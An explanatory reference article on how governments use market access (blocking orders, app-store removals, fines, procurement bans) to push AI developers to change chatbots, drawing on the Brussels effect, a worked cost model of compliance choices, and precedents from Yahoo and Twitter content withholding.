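# Can a single country use market access to change how AI models behave?

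## Market access as a means of pressure on AI developers

A government that objects to something a chatbot says or does often cannot send police or inspectors to the company that runs it, because the company is in another country. But the government does control market access, the permission and practical ability to offer a product to users in its territory. It can tell the developer to change the chatbot or lose those users. The developer may refuse, or it may change the chatbot for that country alone or for the whole world.

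In an early attempt by Turkey, a court in Ankara blocked access on 9 July 2025 to some content from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities said Grok had insulted President Tayyip Erdogan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Ataturk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a Turkish internet law expert who spoke of about 50 posts. Blocking posts hides what a chatbot has already written, but does not by itself stop it from writing the same thing again. To prevent that, a government needs a behavioural requirement, a rule about what a model must or must not say or do, and the developer has to carry it out.

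### What a state can withhold

The bluntest measure is to have the country's internet providers block the service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok in January 2026. In the UK, section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court for an "access restriction order", which requires internet providers or app stores to impede access to a service. The court must find the order proportionate to a risk of significant harm to people in the UK. As far as possible, the order must affect only UK users and not interfere with their access to other internet services.

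App stores give a country narrower leverage. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app became unavailable in the South Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores while the company discussed privacy concerns with the country's data protection commission. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reported that people who already had the app could keep using it, as could anyone on a personal computer. One market analysis had counted about 1.2 million South Koreans using DeepSeek on smartphones in late January, so the measure mainly stopped the company from gaining new users there.

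A regulator may also have to persuade app stores to block an app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under a notice procedure in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to review the notice promptly, but it was up to them whether to block the app.

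A state can also restrict a service's income and visibility. Section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets a court order payment firms, advertising networks and search engines to stop serving a provider that keeps breaking the rules. The site stays reachable, but the provider can no longer easily charge its British users or find new ones.

Governments are also customers and employers, and in that role they can ban a product without going to court. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* lists Taiwan, Australia and four US states, including New York and Texas, that barred DeepSeek from government devices. Such bans deprive the developer of public contracts and do some damage to its reputation, but they leave the private market open.

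Finally, a country can withdraw a developer's legal right to operate. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, ordered DeepSeek to limit its processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to a ban, and the authority announced it as one in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

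### Orders, fines and threats

Governments rarely start by blocking a service. In Britain, Ofcom normally issues a decision against the provider first and goes to court only if the failure continues. It can ask the court to order internet providers to restrict access only where cutting off payments and advertising has not been enough, or probably would not be. Where waiting is too dangerous, section 147 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows interim orders based on a likely failure. Ofcom has used these powers sparingly. According to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*, it announced only in May 2026 that it was preparing to apply for a court order, against a suicide forum it had already fined.

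Fines are the more common penalty. Ofcom can impose up to £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, though its largest fine up to February 2026 was £1.4 million, against a pornography company. According to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026), bailiffs can seize a company's British assets, but if it has none, Ofcom must search for assets abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Ofcom can have a site blocked only if the company is still breaching its safety duties, not merely because a fine is unpaid. Neither Ofcom nor the British courts can use these powers to shut a website down globally. The heaviest penalty available against a company with no assets in the country is therefore the loss of that country's users, and the strength of that threat depends on how valuable those users are to the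 company.

A government can also threaten to legislate. The UK's online safety law does not yet cover every chatbot, and in December 2026 the British government opened a seven-week consultation on closing the gap (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). A developer that expects such a law has a reason to adjust early, while the details are still undecided.

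### The model and the product

Nearly all of these measures apply to products, which are distinct from the models inside them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) defines foundation models as general-purpose, pre-trained AI systems that companies can use to make a wide range of products. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A product such as ChatGPT combines a model with standing instructions, filters that check requests and answers, an interface and terms of use.

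One model, or two very similar ones, can behave differently in different products. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic offered its Mythos 5 model only to organisations it had vetted, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, reports that Anthropic described Fable 5 as being of the same class, with extra guardrails that switched the user to an older model if a request looked dangerous.

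Regulators mostly target the product because laws on personal data, illegal content and consumer protection apply to services offered to the public. A regulator can also test a product by typing into it, whereas the weights usually sit on the developer's servers. But action against a product can leave the model available elsewhere. The Italian and German measures against DeepSeek's app, for example, did not affect copies of its models, which anyone can download and run because the company publishes the weights. A government that only wants to stop certain answers may not need the model to change, since a filter in front of it may be enough.

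### Four possible responses

Siegmann and Anderljung divide the developer's choice into two decisions. The developer first decides whether to stay in the market that made the new rule. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a separate version for that market.

Selling one compliant version everywhere is a worldwide change. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, gives the example of Apple and Google, which came to apply the standards of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, across their global markets. Keeping a separate version is a geo-fenced change: the developer alters the product only for users it places in the country concerned. DeepSeek did something like this in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes how the company returned to the app stores in April 2025 after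 accepting part of the government's recommendations, with a Korean-language privacy policy that refers to Korean law. (The concession was about data handling. It did not touch what the chatbot says.)

A company can respond to a country's rules by withdrawing from its market, which can be the cheapest option for a small firm. According to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*, four file-sharing services under investigation in the UK blocked visitors with UK IP addresses instead of putting the required safety measures in place.

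Some companies stay in a market without obeying its rules, a fourth response that the two-decision scheme leaves out. When the Italian authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Less than three weeks later, it was cooperating with the South Korean commission. Both authorities had raised privacy concerns, so the subject of the complaint is unlikely to explain the difference. The number of South Korean users or the removal from the app stores may explain it, but DeepSeek's conduct in two countries is too little evidence to tell.

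### The California effect and the Brussels effect

A geo-fenced change is enough to give a government what it asked for at home, but a worldwide change also gives it influence over people it does not govern. Political scientists were studying that possibility long before chatbots existed. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, David Vogel argued that trade can push rules upwards. Many critics of free trade had predicted the opposite, a "race to the bottom" in which countries loosen their rules to attract business. Vogel's model case was California, whose strict limits on car emissions bound every manufacturer that wanted to sell in its very large car market. Once the manufacturers had the technology, building all their cars to one standard could be cheaper than running two production lines, and other states went on to tighten their own limits. The California effect, as this is called, is only a tendency.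 The essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume that grew out of Vogel's book, found movement towards stricter standards but also continuing differences between countries.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended the idea to the European Union and the world economy. She distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de facto Brussels effect, a multinational company adjusts its product to EU rules to sell in Europe, finds a single version more profitable than several, and applies the EU rules everywhere without other governments asking it to. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments write the EU's rules into their own law. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explains how the first leads to the second. Companies that already comply have a motive to lobby for such laws, which put the same burden on domestic competitors that never exported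 to Europe.

Bradford maintains that none of this is coercion of other countries, since the EU threatens only to keep non-complying products out of its own market. Each company decides whether to offer the European version worldwide, depending on conditions such as the cost of keeping separate versions. A government can therefore use the threat of exclusion to get a chatbot changed for its own citizens, but the change reaches other countries only if the developer finds it convenient to apply it there.

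Both effects also depend on the strictest rule satisfying everyone, as when a car that meets California's limits is also legal in a laxer state. This is not always true of rules about what chatbots say. One government may forbid an answer that another wants its citizens to be able to read, so no single version of the chatbot would satisfy both.

Researchers disagree about how far the Brussels effect extends to AI. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the EU adopted its AI Act, tentatively expected companies to follow parts of the law outside the EU and other governments to copy parts of it. Crum, writing a year after its adoption, finds the act too procedural and open-ended to serve as a world standard, and expects governments to borrow from one another instead. His view is also a forecast, since much of the act was not yet in operation when he wrote.

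### Why the EU is a poor guide to a single country

Most of the evidence on market access as a source of power comes from the EU, a bloc of 27 states. Bradford put the EU market in 2014 at 500 million consumers and about $17 trillion a year, compared with about $5 trillion for Japan. Few exporters could replace the sales they would lose by leaving a market that large. Most countries are in a much weaker position. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the bloc, a threshold higher than the population of most member states.

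According to Bradford, a market's influence over a company depends not only on the market's size but also on how much the company sells there compared with elsewhere. EU rules on recycling cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. She argues that a jurisdiction also needs a regulator with the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules, and a political preference for strict ones. By her account, the United States and China each lacked at least one of these despite their size, and in 2012 she called the EU the only jurisdiction with this kind of influence across many fields. Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that China's rules will spread through companies' product decisions, because firms often make a separate version for China already, which lets them comply fully there without changing what they offer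 elsewhere.

A success by a single EU member is also weak evidence of what a country like Brazil or South Korea could achieve. Regulators in Italy and Berlin acted against DeepSeek on their own initiative, but they were enforcing the GDPR, which applies in all 27 EU states. A company that complies with an Italian regulator's demands may be thinking of its access to the other 26 states, whereas Brazil and South Korea can each offer access only to their own market.

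### Foreign markets and home governments

The points above concern foreign governments. A developer's own government has much more power over it, because the company's staff, offices, bank accounts and servers are within its reach and it can regulate exports as well as sales. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive to halt foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without giving details of its security concern. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed. It switched both models off worldwide, although the order concerned only foreign nationals, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how a Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 led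 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI-companion apps. Neither episode is evidence of what a foreign country can achieve by restricting market access, because a developer can leave a foreign market far more easily than its home country.

Home governments also interfere in dealings between developers and foreign states. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, warned technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might break American law. According to Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025), the agency was particularly worried that companies would simplify compliance with European and British rules by adopting one policy worldwide. A worldwide change is the cheapest to build, but it may therefore expose an American developer to a legal risk at home that a geo-fenced change does not.

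## How a developer chooses between complying everywhere, complying locally and leaving

When a foreign country makes a demand, a developer has to consider the users it would lose by refusing, the engineering work, and the reaction of customers elsewhere if their product changes too, besides any trouble with its own government. Bradford's account of the Brussels effect is the usual starting point for predicting the outcome, though many of her examples come from industries such as chemicals, farming and air travel, where separating one country's product from another's can be very expensive.

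### Bradford's five conditions

According to Bradford, one jurisdiction's rules spread through the market only under five conditions. Three are a large market, a capable regulator and a preference for strict rules. A fourth is that the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, which she calls an inelastic target. Food safety rules meet this condition because shoppers stay where they are, so a producer must either follow the rules or give up selling to them. Traders, however, can avoid a tax on financial trades by taking their business to another financial centre.

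The fifth condition is that companies cannot divide their production between markets, or would lose money by doing so. Bradford said in a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, that this condition explains the most in her theory, because it shows why companies follow one rule worldwide in some cases and take advantage of laxer rules abroad in others.

Sometimes there is a legal obstacle to complying only locally. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the whole deal ended, although the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical. Bradford wrote in 2014 that Google had to adjust its worldwide operations to European privacy standards because it had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. In other cases, a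 producer could make a separate version for each market, but doing so costs too much. American farmers who want to grow genetically modified crops for the home market and unmodified ones for Europe need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, so some grow only varieties that the EU has approved.

A company that can divide its production cheaply will follow a strict country's rules only in that country. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, which lets them vary prices, release dates and content restrictions by region. Employers follow European rules on working hours in Europe without extending them to staff elsewhere.

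AI fits this fifth condition less well than the other four, because a developer can leave a model as it is and add a filter for users in one country. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the earlier in production a local version has to split from the global one, the more the company pays to maintain both. They call the stage at which the versions split the "forking point", and an early split "early forking". If a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train a second model. If the company can meet a rule at the last stage, the split costs little. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

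Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, give reasons to think that AI is harder to divide by region than such examples suggest. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and most other providers build their products on top of those. A small provider therefore cannot make a European edition of the model it depends on, and even a large one might find maintaining separate infrastructure for Europe too expensive. This argument works well for rules that affect how companies train a model, but less well for a rule about what a chatbot may say, if a filter is enough to satisfy the regulator.

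The other conditions are less in doubt. Most people will keep using whatever is available where they live. Some can get around a national version with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, and a business that buys AI services can move some of its operations abroad. Almada and Radu also point out that the EU is not the strictest regulator of every kind of AI, since other jurisdictions have proposed tougher rules for recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online.

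### A simple model of the choice

The model that follows is this reference's own. It takes over the comparison that Siegmann and Anderljung make between one version and two, and adds the option of refusing. It uses six quantities:

- R is the profit the company expects from the country that makes the demand.
- K is the basic cost of complying, which the company pays whether it changes the product locally or worldwide. Legal advice and the design of the new behaviour belong here.
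- D is the extra cost of a separate version for that country, including the work of identifying which users should get it.
- G is the net cost of changing the product worldwide: lost sales to people who preferred the old version, extra running costs and legal risk at home, minus any gain in reputation.
- P is the cost of encouraging other governments to make demands of their own once they see that the company gives in.
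- q is the chance that an effective block follows a refusal.

A company that has decided to comply picks the cheaper way of doing it. It changes the product worldwide if G is below D, and otherwise makes a separate version. Complying leaves it with R minus K, minus the smaller of G and D, minus P. If it refuses, it keeps the whole of R unless the government manages to block it, so on average it keeps (1 − q)R. Complying is the better choice only if

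qR > K + min(G, D) + P

where min(G, D) means the smaller of the two. The left side is what the company can expect to lose by refusing, and the right side is what it costs to obey.

As an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, suppose K is 5 and G is 30. A filter for one country costs 2, and training a separate model costs 60. The large market is worth 200 and the small one 20. Initially, P is zero and q is 1, meaning that a block is certain to follow a refusal.

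| Market | How the company would make a local version | Chance of a block | Expected loss from refusing | Cheapest cost of complying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Filter | 1 | 200 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Geo-fenced change |
| Small | Filter | 1 | 20 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Geo-fenced change |
| Large | Separate training | 1 | 200 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Worldwide change |
| Small | Separate training | 1 | 20 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Withdrawal |
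| Small | Filter | 0.1 | 2 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Non-compliance |
| Small | Separate training | 0.1 | 2 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Non-compliance |

If a filter is available, both countries get what they asked for, but neither influences the product abroad, even though one market is worth 200 and the other 20. Market size matters much more when a local version would need separate training. The company then prefers to change its product for everyone, at a total cost of 35. It will do this to stay in the larger market, but it leaves the smaller one, where complying would lose it 15.

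The last two rows cover a weak threat. If the chance of an effective block is only one in ten, the company can expect to lose 2 by refusing the small country, which is less than even the filter would cost. It therefore changes nothing and keeps 18 on average, compared with 13 if it had complied. The filter becomes worthwhile for the company only if the small country has a better than 35% chance of blocking the service, compared with 3.5% for the large one. A small country can therefore gain more by making its threat credible than by asking for less, because even if the filter were free, the company would still have to pay a K of 5, which is more than the 2 it expects to lose by refusing.

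### What the six quantities leave out

The inequality leaves out fines, which can make the company either comply or leave. In the small country with a one in ten chance of a block, the company will install the filter if expected fines exceed 5. But if a local version needs separate training, expected fines of 5 or 10 don't change the company's choice, and fines above 18 make it leave. A government that raises fines without considering the cost of compliance may therefore lose the service instead of changing it.

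The profit at stake in a country (R) is hard to measure. Siegmann and Anderljung note that many AI companies lose money for years, some even after going public. Such a company may be losing money in a country this year, which would give it no reason to comply if it counted only current profit. In practice it will count the profit it hopes to make later from the same users. The strength of a threat to cut off market access therefore depends on the company's own expectations, which a regulator can only guess at.

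The cost of maintaining a separate version for one country depends partly on what the company has already built. If it already has separate versions because, say, a law requires it to store data inside the country, adding one more difference costs little. The cost of identifying users also varies with the law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that a good-faith check, such as looking at the user's IP address, would generally be enough for the EU. A regulator that punished every mistake would raise that cost, and could in principle make it cheaper to change the model worldwide.

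The cost of extending compliance to users in other countries depends on the kind of work a rule requires. Once a developer has written a warning, showing it to another million people costs almost nothing. Extending human review can cost much more. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and expect such numbers to grow almost in proportion to the number of users as long as software cannot do the job. A company that has to hire reviewers for one country therefore has a strong reason not to offer the same service everywhere.

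Siegmann and Anderljung also assume, for simplicity, that a product that satisfies the EU satisfies every other government. But when two countries' rules on speech conflict, no single version can comply with both, so the company must offer separate versions or leave one of the markets.

P, the cost of the demands that giving in would invite elsewhere, may explain why a company would fight a demand that costs it very little. In the small market where a block is certain, the company makes a profit of 13 with the filter, so if P is more than 13, it does better to give up the market. A cheap local filter might even increase P, because it shows other governments that the company can make one. P is probably highest for demands that many governments would like to copy, such as limits on criticism of their leaders. Nobody outside the company can observe P directly, so it is easy to cite P as the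 reason for any refusal after the event. Such claims need some independent evidence.

### Cost-driven and voluntary worldwide changes

In the example, the large country gets a worldwide change because training a separate version costs more than changing the product for everyone. The company would have preferred to keep the old product elsewhere. This cost-driven compliance is the core of Bradford's theory. She cites Dow Chemical, which announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods.

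Some companies could sell different versions of their products in different markets but choose not to. In the 2021 interview, Bradford said they may want a uniform brand, or to show customers and investors that they hold themselves to high standards. Some cannot risk letting customers elsewhere think the company values their interests less than those of Europeans. Nestlé has faced this complaint for making and selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies are particularly exposed to criticism over double standards, because the press is eager to report on them and their own employees have protested against company policy.

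In the model, such a company has a negative G, meaning that it gains from offering the new version to everyone. It may still not have made the change unprompted, because K would have exceeded the gain. Suppose that G is −4 and K is 5, with the small market and the one in ten chance of a block. The company would lose 1 by making the change on its own initiative. Once the country threatens it, the company can expect to lose 2 by refusing, so it complies worldwide. The weak threat from a small market changes the product for everyone, but only because customers elsewhere already wanted most of what the government was asking for.

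Cost-driven and voluntary worldwide compliance look the same from outside but respond differently to later events. If engineers find a way to replace separate training with a filter, D falls from 60 to 2 and the developer limits the cost-driven change to the country that requires it. Bradford allowed for this kind of development in 2014, when she wrote that new technology might overcome the difficulty of separating internet searches by country and that companies had an incentive to develop products that are easier to divide. The voluntary change would survive because it never depended on D, but it could be undone by a shift in public taste or an objection from the developer's home government.

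Before crediting a country with a worldwide change, one needs to know whether the company could have made a local version cheaply, and whether its customers, its staff or other governments were pressing it at the same time. In 2020, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all announced that they would not supply facial recognition to American police departments. The European Commission proposed its restrictions on live facial recognition by police only in April 2021. If the proposal had come first, the announcements would have looked like a success for European market power.

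### Forecasts for the EU's AI Act

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to particular rules in the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. ChatGPT had not yet appeared, and EU lawmakers were still arguing about whether the act should cover general-purpose models.

Europe's outright bans probably do little to change AI products elsewhere, because a company can comply by no longer selling the banned product in Europe. The ban on manipulation might have had wider effects if it had covered social media recommender systems, since companies might then have redesigned those systems from an early stage.

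Siegmann and Anderljung's most confident forecasts concern systems that the EU's AI Act calls high-risk, which carry the heaviest duties. Medical devices were the clearest case, because manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide and changing it only for Europe could force them to repeat expensive studies of safety and effectiveness. They were less sure about software that hires or manages workers, and they expected little effect outside Europe on credit scoring and most government uses, where suppliers already work country by country.

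They also considered each duty separately. A company that sets up a risk management system for Europe has already paid most of the cost and may as well use it everywhere. The same is true of technical documentation, which some customers abroad will appreciate and few will object to. Requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity would spread if companies met them by improving the underlying model. Rules on training data might or might not spread. They apply early in production, which makes two versions expensive, but if regulators read them as requiring European data, companies would need a separate European model despite the expense.

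Siegmann and Anderljung thought a worldwide effect was likely for some foundation models if the final law covered them, the market for high-risk uses grew, and compliance meant changing how the models were trained. Developers would have less reason to change the model for everyone if they could comply by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or by filtering the answers.

Of the rules Siegmann and Anderljung made forecasts about, the closest to a behavioural requirement is the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. They expected this duty to have only a very weak effect outside Europe, because a company can show the notice only to European visitors. It would spread further only if customers came to see such notices as a sign of a trustworthy product.

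Alex Engler had reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He argued that the notice is so trivial that no company would build a separate chatbot for Europeans to avoid it, so most websites would show it to everyone. He made an exception for smartphone apps, which companies often produce country by country anyway. Both forecasts rely on the notice being cheap. In the model, D and G are both close to zero, so a very small difference between them decides the outcome. Costs alone cannot settle a case like this, and habit or a wish to keep the website simple may matter more.

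Engler expected the act as a whole to have less influence outside Europe than EU politicians did. He agreed that rules for AI inside regulated products would affect manufacturers worldwide, since factories save money by making one version, but he thought that foreign companies, governments and international standards bodies would help write the detailed standards. For other high-risk systems, he distinguished connected platforms from local software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, which makes it hard to keep a European version separate. A firm that builds a separate hiring model for each employer can follow the act in Europe and ignore most of it elsewhere because, he reasoned, code is much more flexible than a conveyor belt. A chatbot falls between these two cases, since one model may serve the whole world but the developer can still adjust its answers for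 each place.

Almada and Radu, writing in February 2024 when the text was nearly final, also expected a limited Brussels effect, mainly for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. They were mainly concerned that the rules that did spread could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. The EU has no general power to legislate on those rights, so it wrote the act under its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law, which defines risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a faulty machine but much less well for damage to democracy, or for many small intrusions that add up to a serious one. If companies worldwide adopt the technical standards, and the public takes a certificate as proof that a system respects people's rights, protection could end up weaker than it would have been under other laws, which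 is the "side-effect" in the paper's title. This depends on people trusting the certificate more than they should, and Almada and Radu offer reasons to expect this but no measurements. Still, their argument applies to any government that turns a broad aim into a technical test, because the test may be adopted elsewhere without achieving the aim.

Forecasts that the EU AI Act would have a narrow effect abroad have so far been more accurate than forecasts of a broad one. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it likely that other governments would copy parts of the act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that the act has had little global impact, and quotes the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who blames its complex mix of product safety audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. According to JD Supra's *On the Eighth Day of Data… AI Regulation* (2025), governments seemed to be leaning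 towards the looser approach of Britain and the United States going into 2026. Almada wrote in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025) that the act was likely to have limited reach as a global standard.

The evidence on companies is more favourable to the EU but harder to interpret. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the firms that cited the act in their disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based". The percentage covers only firms that cited the act, so it does not show how common such firms are. Citing the act also does not show whether a company changed its products, or for whom. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) similarly argues that companies'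 written policies are not the real test of the law.

Most of the forecasts about high-risk systems cannot be tested yet. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reports that the EU has moved the deadline for complying with the rules on those systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For foundation models, one of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions has been met, because the act has applied since August 2025 to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. But the duties JD Supra lists for these companies concern transparency and copyright, so a developer could meet them worldwide without changing what its chatbot says.

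The disagreement about chatbot notices would be a better test, because users see the notices. It would require comparing what the same chatbot shows people inside and outside Europe, which can't be done by counting company disclosures. A 2018 California law that requires large websites to disclose their bots might have offered some evidence, since some commentators expected it to change practice beyond the state. But when Siegmann and Anderljung looked four years later, they found no published evaluation of it.

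## Platform content rules: local blocking and worldwide removal

Courts and regulators were ordering websites to hide material from their countries' citizens more than twenty years before anyone made such demands of a chatbot. In an early case, a company said it could not separate one country's users from the rest. Once companies could do this, the dispute became whether blocking material in one country was enough.

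### Yahoo and the Nazi auctions

In April 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism group, wrote to Yahoo's headquarters in California to complain about the Nazi objects on sale through its website. French law prohibited such sales, and LICRA told Yahoo to stop them "at least on the French Territory". Yahoo's French site already followed French law, but the auctions were on yahoo.com, which was aimed at Americans and ran on servers in California. Anyone in France could still open it. On 22 May a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block access from France to the auctions and to any pages that defended Nazism or disputed its crimes.

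Yahoo objected that no technical solution would let it comply fully, so the court asked three experts. Their findings appear in a later American appeal ruling, *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (9th Cir. 2006). They found that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France, and was already doing so to show them advertisements in French. Two of the experts thought that asking visitors to the Nazi auctions for their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90%. The third doubted that enough people would answer honestly. In November the French court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

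In early 2001 Yahoo banned items that could promote or glorify violent racist groups from all auctions and classified advertisements on yahoo.com. The ban applied to Americans as well as the French. Yahoo said it adopted the policy for independent reasons, not in response to the French orders.

The experts' report makes it hard to argue that Yahoo changed its site for everyone because it could not make a French version. But a filter that missed one French visitor in ten might not have satisfied an order to make access impossible, and a general ban reduced the risk of violating that order. The timing suggests that the orders had some influence, though it doesn't show how much. Yahoo also did not do everything the court had asked. After the change, an American judge found copies of *Mein Kampf* and coins with swastikas still on sale on the site, and could still reach pages denying the Holocaust.

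The same judge ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented American courts from enforcing the French orders. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit had the case dismissed on procedural grounds. The French court had still not imposed a penalty, and the French groups said they would not ask for one if Yahoo maintained its level of compliance. The groups had obtained most of what they wanted, even though the orders were probably unenforceable in the United States.

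### How a platform withholds a post in one country

Estimating users' locations has since become routine. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, writes in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that big platforms typically block users in a country from seeing content known to be illegal there. The best-documented system belongs to X, called Twitter until 2023.

A court or government agency first sends the company a legal demand that lists particular posts or accounts, and the company reviews them. If a post breaks the platform's own rules, the company can remove it worldwide. If it breaks only the country's law and the company accepts the demand, the company adds that country to a list attached to the post. Users who appear to be in the country then see a notice that the company has withheld the post, while everyone else can still read it.

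Twitter complied with 31.2% of the roughly 42,200 legal requests it received in the first half of 2020, according to *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021). By Twitter's own count, it withheld 3,215 accounts and 28,370 tweets between 2012 and July 2020. It also removed 97,987 accounts from the platform after legal requests. Since Twitter normally withheld material that its own rules allowed, most of the removed accounts had probably broken those rules. A government can therefore get a worldwide removal by reporting something the company already prohibits, which changes how the company enforces its rules but not what they prohibit.

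The list of countries attached to each post also lets researchers see which countries blocked which posts. Elmas and colleagues searched a 1% sample of all tweets and found 583,437 that had been withheld, including retweets. Thirteen countries appeared in the data, but 98% of the withheld tweets were blocked in five: Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia.

These governments used the same tool for different purposes. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort withheld posts by type. The largest group was harmful content, such as racism, hate speech and obscenity, in Germany and France, and political speech in India and Turkey. They studied only posts in English, which is a serious limitation, especially for Turkey. But Elmas and colleagues, who included other languages,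 found a similar pattern in the hashtags. Accounts withheld in Germany and France mostly promoted far-right material, those in India wrote about Kashmir, and the number withheld in Turkey rose most sharply during a Turkish military operation in Syria.

Most of the withheld users said they lived outside the country that had blocked them. Many of those blocked in Turkey seemed to be emigrants writing in Turkish from Germany or the United States, and many of those blocked in India or Russia were in neighbouring or hostile countries. Blocking lets a government cut these people off from readers at home even though it cannot easily arrest them.

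Withholding an account reduces its reach. Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025), in *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, followed 197 accounts that Twitter had withheld entirely. In the first 30 days, the typical number of retweets fell from 24 to 18 a day and likes from 20 to 15. The number of followers gained each day fell from 140 to 15. In a comparison group, retweets and likes did not fall, and daily follower gains fell only from 65 to 56. The comparison accounts were matched only on number of followers and may have differed in other ways, but the gap between the groups is large.

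The effect was much weaker for accounts whose readers were elsewhere. Çetinkaya and Elmas also examined 38 Russian state-linked accounts, including those of Russia Today and Sputnik, that Twitter withheld across the EU and the UK in March 2022. They found no statistically significant change overall. Most accounts aimed at EU readers grew more slowly or shrank, while some aimed at other regions kept gaining followers.

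A government that wants to limit what its own population reads can therefore largely do so by having a company block posts only in that country, and the company has little reason to do more. This method depends on posts being fixed, so that an order can list each one. No order can list a chatbot's future answers, so its developer has to block a whole subject or kind of answer.

### Orders with worldwide reach

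Because VPNs let people get around local blocks, some courts and regulators have asked platforms to remove content worldwide. Keller says such orders are relatively rare, mainly because judges do not want foreign courts to regulate speech in their own country in return.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a trade secrets dispute, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an injunction requiring Google to remove material from its search results in every country. The court reasoned that the case did not affect free speech, that other countries would probably decide it the same way, and that the plaintiffs should not have to sue in each of them. It said a Canadian court might amend the order if obeying it would force Google to break another country's law. Google then obtained an American ruling that US law did not oblige it to remove the material, but a lower Canadian court left the order in place because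 US law did not forbid the removal.

The EU's "right to be forgotten" lets people ask a search engine to drop certain results about them. France's data protection authority, CNIL, wanted Google to drop such results worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that existing EU law did not require this, noting that many other countries do not recognise the right or approach it differently. The court accepted that EU lawmakers could impose a worldwide duty, since a link seen abroad may affect someone inside the EU. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), Google did have to remove the results from its versions for all EU countries and discourage users there from reaching them through foreign versions. The ruling did not stop national authorities from ordering worldwide removal under their own law.

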